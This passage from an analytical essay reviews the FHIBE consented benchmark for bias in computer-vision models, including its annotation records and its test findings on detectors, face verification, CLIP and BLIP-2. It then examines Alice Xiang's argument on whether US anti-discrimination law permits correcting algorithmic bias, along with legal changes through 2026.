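FHIBE is far more varied than CCv2, which mostly shows people indoors and facing the camera, but less varied than the datasets made without consent. Its backgrounds are the main weakness, since the people in it look about as varied as those in FACET. The diversity scores depend on the image model, so Zhao and colleagues had advised using several. The FHIBE team used only one, SEER.

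People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture. This probably explains why models scored higher on FHIBE than on scraped datasets for many tasks. A high score on FHIBE is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well on images of crowded streets.

### Recording who did the labelling

Annotators' backgrounds can affect what they notice, so Andrews and colleagues want datasets to record annotators' age, pronouns and ancestry. They also want datasets to keep individual answers, because a majority vote treats every minority view as an error. Zhao and colleagues add that agreement between annotators is still a sensible check where there is one right answer. Outlining an arm has one right answer, but judging whether a comment is offensive may not.

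FHIBE follows this advice closely by linking each label to an anonymous annotator and publishing the separate answers. If a reviewer disagreed with a participant about a visible trait such as eye colour, FHIBE kept both answers. Xiang and colleagues report that 283 of the 333 annotators disclosed their demographics, but only 29 of the vendors' 79 quality reviewers did. Hutiri and Hoag give different totals of 296 annotators and 184 reviewers.

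A datasheet answers standard questions about why people made a dataset, what it contains and how others may use it. Under FHIBE's datasheet, nobody may use the images to evaluate emotion recognition or law enforcement tools. This stops developers from using participants' faces to improve police face recognition, but it also stops critics from using FHIBE to show that a police system is more likely to misidentify people like Nijeer Parks.

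### How the bias tests worked

Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight narrow tasks:

- finding people
- finding faces
- outlining people
- locating points on the body
- labelling the parts of a face
- verifying that two faces match
- reconstructing a face from a compressed code
- sharpening a blurry face

For every task except face verification, which compares pairs of pictures, the researchers could score each image separately and compare groups of at least ten people. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to be higher than another's. Because thousands of comparisons would produce some differences by chance, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, for example, a difference would count only if its p-value was below 0.0005. They then measured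 the largest gap as 1 minus the ratio of the worst group's median score to the best group's, so a gap of 0.25 means the worst group's median was a quarter lower.

The models most often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They most often did worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But individual models departed from this pattern. The worst group for the face detector RetinaFace was people of African ancestry with light skin (type II) who used "he", while the best group for another detector, MTCNN, had the same ancestry and skin type but used "she". So developers can't assume a bias in one model will appear in another.

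Gaps were widest between groups defined by several attributes, especially when these included both skin tone and ancestry. This supports testing combinations of attributes, but part of the gap may be a statistical artifact. Dividing people into more and smaller groups makes very high and very low results more likely, and the Bonferroni correction doesn't reduce the measured gap.

People's activities affected the models' performance as much as their demographics did. MTCNN's performance gap between people lying down and people swimming was 0.38, as large as its widest demographic gap. Models also outlined people better in pictures from Angola than in those from Morocco. The Angolan pictures showed people closer to the camera and with more of their bodies visible, so Xiang and colleagues suspect that the photographs caused the difference, rather than a bias against Moroccans.

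### Why two benchmarks disagreed about skin tone

Person detectors seemed to favour lighter skin on FACET and darker skin on FHIBE, so a developer who used only one benchmark could have tried to fix the wrong bias. On FACET, the detector Faster R-CNN had an average recall of 0.81 for people with the lightest skin and 0.79 for those with the darkest. On FHIBE, it scored 0.88 and 0.92. Average recall is roughly the share of people a detector finds, averaged over stricter and looser rules for how precisely it must locate them.

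Xiang and colleagues looked for an explanation in FHIBE's other labels. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to predict the detector's score on each image from labels such as pose, interactions and the shape of the picture. They then used a single decision tree to see whether each of the most useful labels was associated with better or worse scores. One important factor for Faster R-CNN was how many of 33 marked body points were visible, with better scores when more of the body was in view.

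The team repeated the skin tone comparison using only images with many visible body points and found no significant difference. They conclude that most of the gap came from images in which part of the body was hidden.

This diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The check used FHIBE's images, so it doesn't establish why results on FACET favoured lighter skin. It also used fewer images, which makes a real difference harder to detect. And the detector might still perform differently across skin tones when bodies are partly hidden, which is common in traffic. Ruling this out would require comparing people of different skin tones whose bodies were hidden to the same degree. Xiang and colleagues accept that their analysis is observational and can't establish the cause of every gap.

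### Hair and face recognition

Hair accounted for several differences in model performance between groups. Face detectors were better at finding people who use "she" than people who use "he". For RetinaFace, one reason was that men without visible hair were often bald, while women without visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear that left the edge of the face clear. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly.

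Face verification was more accurate for people who use "he" than for people who use "she". The team set each model to wrongly accept only one in 1,000 pairs of different people, then counted how many genuine matches it recognised. FaceNet (2015) recognised 82% for "he" and 60% for "she", ArcFace (2019) 98% and 87%, and CurricularFace (2020) 99% and 97%. Xiang and colleagues attributed the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles among people who use "she". A developer could make the model less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more women's faces, which would ease the conflict between privacy and fairness. The evidence is a correlation, and retraining a model on varied hairstyles would be a better test.

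The same results are less reliable for small groups. ArcFace recognised only 72% of genuine matches among people of Oceanian ancestry, but that group had 11 people and the estimate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

### Stereotypes in general-purpose models

The team also tested two general-purpose models that link images and text. CLIP, from 2021, chooses the description that best fits a picture, and BLIP-2, from 2023, answers questions about it. Both are old by late 2026, so developers can't use the results to determine whether current models have the same biases.

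When CLIP could choose between gendered and neutral descriptions, it gave a neutral one such as "a photo of a person" to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she". Xiang and colleagues interpret this as CLIP treating men as the default person. CLIP also often got gender wrong for people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair. Outsiders may find it difficult to repeat this test on newer models because FHIBE's terms forbid predicting participants' gender.

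CLIP was also more likely to describe people of African or Asian ancestry as being in rural places. FHIBE doesn't label places as rural or urban, so some of these descriptions may have been right. The evidence about indoor scenes is stronger, because CLIP recognised them more accurately when the team blacked out the person, especially if the person had African ancestry. Seeing the person had apparently made CLIP more likely to misidentify the scene.

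BLIP-2 sometimes described a person as likeable "because she is a woman". Asked about people's jobs, it sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief", following stereotypes about gender and ancestry. The team also asked what each person had been convicted of, which a model should refuse to answer from a photograph. BLIP-2 gave toxic answers to this question more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". The team counted an answer as toxic if it contained a listed word such as "theft" or "crime", and almost any direct answer would contain one. The overall rate therefore means little, but the differences between groups are good evidence of bias because the question was the same for every photograph.

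## Whether US law permits methods that correct bias

A benchmark such as FHIBE can reveal a bias, but some ways of correcting it treat people differently because of their race or sex, which US law often forbids. Alice Xiang examined this problem in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021). The project began at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, before she moved to Sony AI. The paper is about algorithms that help make decisions such as whom to hire or release from jail, not computer vision in particular.

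She argues that most methods for correcting bias use protected attributes, such as race or sex, or proxies, which are variables correlated with them, and that US courts prefer decisions that ignore protected attributes. If both are true, the law may permit a biased algorithm but prohibit a corrected version.

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a regulation reflecting this preference. It would have shielded housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if they used no protected attributes or close proxies and predicted something relevant. HUD dropped this protection from its final rule in 2020, concluding that it was too early to regulate algorithms directly.

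### Why ignoring race and sex doesn't remove bias

Amazon revealed in 2018 that it had abandoned a tool for screening job applications. The company had trained it on past applicants' résumés, labelled by whether Amazon had hired the person. Nobody had programmed the tool to consider sex, but because women had been hired less often, it learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges. It also learned to count "women's chess club" against an applicant, even though it counted "chess club" in their favour.

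Deleting such obvious clues does little, because many weak proxies can together predict a person's sex or race. Correcting bias through a proxy can also harm some of the people it is meant to help. Using postal codes in place of race, for example, may help members of a minority who live in mostly minority areas but hurt those who live elsewhere.

Xiang also argues that considering race can make a prediction both fairer and more accurate. She imagines a car insurer whose customers with red cars have more accidents, because flashy cars attract reckless drivers. Some Asian drivers, however, choose red because it is lucky in their culture, and they drive more safely. She gives no numbers, so these are purely illustrative:

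| Red-car drivers | Number | Accidents a year | Fair premium if an accident costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 200 | 10 (5%) | $500 |
| Other | 800 | 80 (10%) | $1,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 90 (9%) | $900 |

An insurer that ignores race has to charge everyone $900, which is $400 too much for each Asian driver.

The example supports the technical premise, but a US court would probably reject the solution, because it would charge two people with the same car different prices based on race. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and Xiang point out in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that even an accurate generalisation about a group may not justify treating its members differently. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a higher drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women for drunk driving.

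### Two ideas of equality

Anti-classification is the principle that the law should forbid sorting people by protected attributes, whatever the purpose. Anti-subordination is the principle that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering group membership. A supporter of anti-classification would object to giving Black applicants extra points as much as to penalizing them, while a supporter of anti-subordination would ask whether the points reduce an existing disadvantage.

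Xiang finds anti-subordination in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a school system discriminated against Chinese-speaking pupils by giving them the same lessons as everyone else, in a language they didn't understand. The Court later moved towards anti-classification. In 2003 it rejected the University of Michigan's policy of giving minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale, but let the university's law school consider race informally. Xiang points out that this distinction makes little sense for an algorithm, which has to give every factor a numerical weight.

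### How a biased algorithm can be lawful

The constitutional cases bind governments, while private companies mainly face statutes such as Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Title VII allows claims for disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It also allows claims for disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

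Under US law, disparate treatment depends on intent, and an employer accused of disparate impact can justify unequal outcomes. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) points out that computer scientists often simplify these concepts, equating disparate treatment with any use of a protected attribute and disparate impact with any unequal outcome.

Xiang shows how an employer could use these rules to defend a biased algorithm. In Xiang's example, the algorithm predicts applicants' first-year performance reviews from their experience and college major. It rejects a woman with an economics degree because computer science graduates, who are mostly men, have had better reviews. If she claims disparate treatment, the employer can point to her lower score, and she then has to prove that the score is a pretext for intentional discrimination.

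If a plaintiff claims disparate impact, the employer can argue that the algorithm is a business necessity because it predicts job performance. The plaintiff then has to propose a less discriminatory method that serves the business equally well. This is difficult because accuracy is tested against the same biased reviews used to build the employer's algorithm, so a fairer algorithm tends to look less accurate.

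That last step is weaker than it seems. The law professor Pauline Kim cites research in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) showing that equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. A less biased model may therefore exist that is just as accurate. Xiang herself uses the fact that such models can differ to explain how a developer could hide an algorithm's reliance on race. But a rejected applicant seldom has the data or expertise to find a less biased model.

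An employer that tries to correct a bias can also face a lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because using them would have meant promoting no Black firefighters. White and Hispanic firefighters who had expected promotion sued. The Supreme Court found disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Some scholars concluded from the ruling that developers can't legally correct an algorithm after training or deploying it.

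Xiang interprets the case more narrowly. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for the exam, whereas people rarely study for an algorithm, and developers often revise algorithms. The Court also accepted the city's earlier efforts to make the exam fair, including a racially balanced panel of assessors. Judges may also have distrusted a city government with political reasons to favour certain groups, a concern that would apply less to a private company.

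Under this reading, revising an algorithm before the next round of applicants is fairly safe legally. Recalculating scores after seeing who would lose out looks much more like what New Haven did. Xiang admits that the Court's view of voluntary corrections is hard to predict.

### Asking what race causes

Xiang proposes that courts ask whether race or sex causes the outcome, rather than whether it appears in the model. Statutes already forbid decisions made "because of" a protected attribute. In a promotion case, the question would be whether the company would have promoted a woman if it had perceived her as a man. That question is easier to answer than what would have happened if she had been born male, since her whole life might have been different. Researchers can test the effect of perception by experiment, as in a well-known study that sent employers identical résumés under different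 names.

In her main example, a company has promoted women less often than men with the same reviews, qualifications and experience. The company builds a model of how it treated men and applies that model to the women's records. It then trains its promotion algorithm on the corrected data.

Suppose 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women had strong reviews, and the company promoted half of these men, a quarter of these women, and nobody else. Its records would then show 25 promotions per 100 men and 10 per 100 women. Applying the men's standard to the women raises their figure to 20. The remaining gap comes from the difference in reviews, so the method removes the double standard without guaranteeing equal results. Xiang thinks a court could regard such a method as neutral.

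She considers other methods riskier. Group fairness methods adjust an algorithm until a chosen figure, such as its approval rate, is the same for each group. Courts may treat this as a quota. These methods can also miss bias against intersectional groups. For example, an algorithm that jailed all white women and Black men but released everyone else could look fair by race alone and by sex alone.

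Another method uses race or sex in training but not in later decisions. Xiang objects that this hides the attribute's role and can make the results less fair and less accurate. But her promotion example may also use sex only in training, so its legal advantage must come from the reason for the correction. A third method requires treating similar people similarly, but someone must define "similar" and may use biased test scores to do it.

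The causal method also requires such judgements. If managers gave women unfairly low reviews, correcting only the promotions would leave that bias in place. Xiang recognises this problem in existing causal methods, where developers must decide whether, for example, test scores are a legitimate reason for unequal admissions. She expects courts to distrust developers who make that decision themselves.

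Critics also dispute whether race can be a cause in the required sense. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor whom Xiang cites, argued in 2019 that one can't change a person's race while keeping the rest of their life the same, because social position and history are part of what race means. Asking about perception answers this objection well when a human recruiter reads a résumé, but less well for a tool like Amazon's, which reacted to colleges and clubs. Someone would have to decide which of these details to change when imagining the applicant as a man, and the result could depend on that choice.

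The causal test also seems to contradict the red-car example. If an insurer considers race, changing a driver's race would change the premium from $1,000 to $500, so that insurer would fail the test, while the one that ignores race would pass.

Legal precedent gives the proposal only limited support. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), which Xiang cites, the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show that a defendant's policy had caused a disparity. This requirement makes a biased algorithm harder to challenge, but it doesn't entitle anyone to use race to correct the bias. The Court urged judges to choose race-neutral remedies, as Xiang acknowledges in a footnote. Her method is a sensible way to decide which differences to correct, but an uncertain legal defence.

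### Correcting an organisation's own discrimination

Ho and Xiang had earlier looked for a legal defence of methods that correct bias in cases about government contracts, where courts have allowed explicit numerical preferences for minority-owned firms. The government must have strong evidence that it played a part in the discrimination it wants to remedy. It typically compares these firms' share of qualified businesses with their share of contracts. If the evidence is strong enough, the government may let these firms win contracts with somewhat higher bids.

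The size of the correction to an algorithm would depend on how much harm the organisation had caused. Ho and Xiang suggest that if Michigan had found that its preference for alumni's children put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, that finding might have justified the 20 points the university gave them.

The same reasoning can also count against correcting bias. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a tool that predicts reoffending to take sex into account, because ignoring sex would make the predictions less accurate. But if courts have convicted women less readily for the same conduct, a separate model for women would reproduce that leniency.

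Ho and Xiang concede that their approach may protect minorities too little. A public agency that trains a hiring algorithm on a technology company's data could inherit the company's bias but be unable to show that the agency itself was responsible for it. An organisation with no history of discrimination could not use this defence. Organisations also have a reason to avoid producing evidence that justifies a correction, because it could help people sue them for past discrimination.

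Private employers have a similar defence under Title VII. Kim describes *United Steelworkers v. Weber*, in which the Supreme Court let Kaiser Aluminum reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers. They held 1.83% of the plant's skilled jobs but made up 39% of the local workforce.

### Race-awareness without discrimination

Kim objects to Ho and Xiang's assumption that race-aware corrections need a special justification. Employers may take race into account in many ways without favouring anyone in a particular decision. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a federal appeals court found no discrimination when an employer advertised a job nationally to attract diverse applicants, even though white men then faced more competition. Kim argues that developers may similarly fix unrepresentative data or change what an algorithm predicts. Since there is no single correct model, people can't easily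 claim a right to the result an earlier version would have given them.

A health-care algorithm from the company Optum used patients' costs to estimate how sick they were. Xiang reports that it underestimated Black patients' needs, because less money goes to their care than to that of equally sick white patients. Researchers needed data on race to discover the bias, but a developer could correct it without considering any patient's race, by predicting health instead of cost.

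Kim's argument considerably weakens the legal premise because, if she is right, developers have many lawful ways to reduce bias. She accepts, however, that some methods are probably unlawful and that it is often unclear whether a model may lawfully use race when making a prediction.

Testing for bias carries even less legal risk, because FHIBE's users compare error rates by ancestry and pronouns but don't use this information to decide how to treat anyone. A developer who retrained a face verification model on more varied hairstyles would still use the same model for everyone. Setting a different matching threshold for women would be riskier, because the system would then treat people differently by sex.

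Anti-discrimination law is therefore a smaller obstacle to testing than privacy law. It can still discourage testing, because a company that finds a bias may face a legal claim whether it corrects it or not. Xiang's article concerns the unfair distribution of things like jobs and liberty, so many failures in computer vision, such as cameras that fail to focus on some faces, fall outside this conflict.

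### Changes in the law since 2021

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court strengthened the legal premise by striking down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities can no longer defend race as one informal factor among many, so the distinction that Xiang found incoherent has largely disappeared. The Court also criticised broad categories such as "Asian", which is a problem for the red-car insurer because red isn't lucky in every Asian culture.

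The ruling partly supports Ho and Xiang, because the Court still allowed remedies for specific past discrimination. But that discrimination must have broken the law, so Michigan's preference for alumni's children probably wouldn't qualify.

Changes to disparate impact law since then have mostly made biased algorithms easier to defend. In the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and start repealing the rules behind them. He argued that disparate impact liability pushes businesses into racial balancing.

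Several agencies then removed disparate impact from their rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department did so in December 2025 (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*), the Transportation Department in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

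The health department's repeal, described in LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, took effect the same month. A hospital that unintentionally used a biased algorithm like Optum's would now face less risk of federal enforcement. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2001 that individuals can't sue under such rules.

Housing law has changed less. HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its disparate impact rules and leave the question to the courts, then reopened the proposal for comment in August. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) explains that court precedent still allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

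In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the employment disparate impact guidelines issued by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the department would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and plaintiffs would have to meet a "robust causality requirement".

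This opinion strongly supports Xiang's conclusion that biased algorithms can be lawful, because her article is about unintentional bias. But it uses causality, the basis of her remedy, to restrict claims against employers rather than to allow corrections. It may also weaken the defence that *Ricci* left open. To use that defence, an employer would need strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, which is harder to show if the law recognises fewer such claims. These changes don't affect her technical premise, since algorithms that ignore race can still be biased.

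National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Employers therefore still have a reason to test their hiring tools, though Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion could complicate their decision to continue.

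A pending Supreme Court case could strengthen the legal premise further. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a dispute over four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The admissions policy doesn't mention race, but pupils from affluent schools, which have more Asian American pupils, need higher test scores to enter a lottery for places. Parents say the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants.

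The justices will consider whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show that it disproportionately harmed their group. If the parents win, some corrections Kim considers safe could become riskier, at least for public bodies. Developers often change an algorithm's data or target to help a particular group, and opponents could challenge that aim even if the algorithm never uses race.
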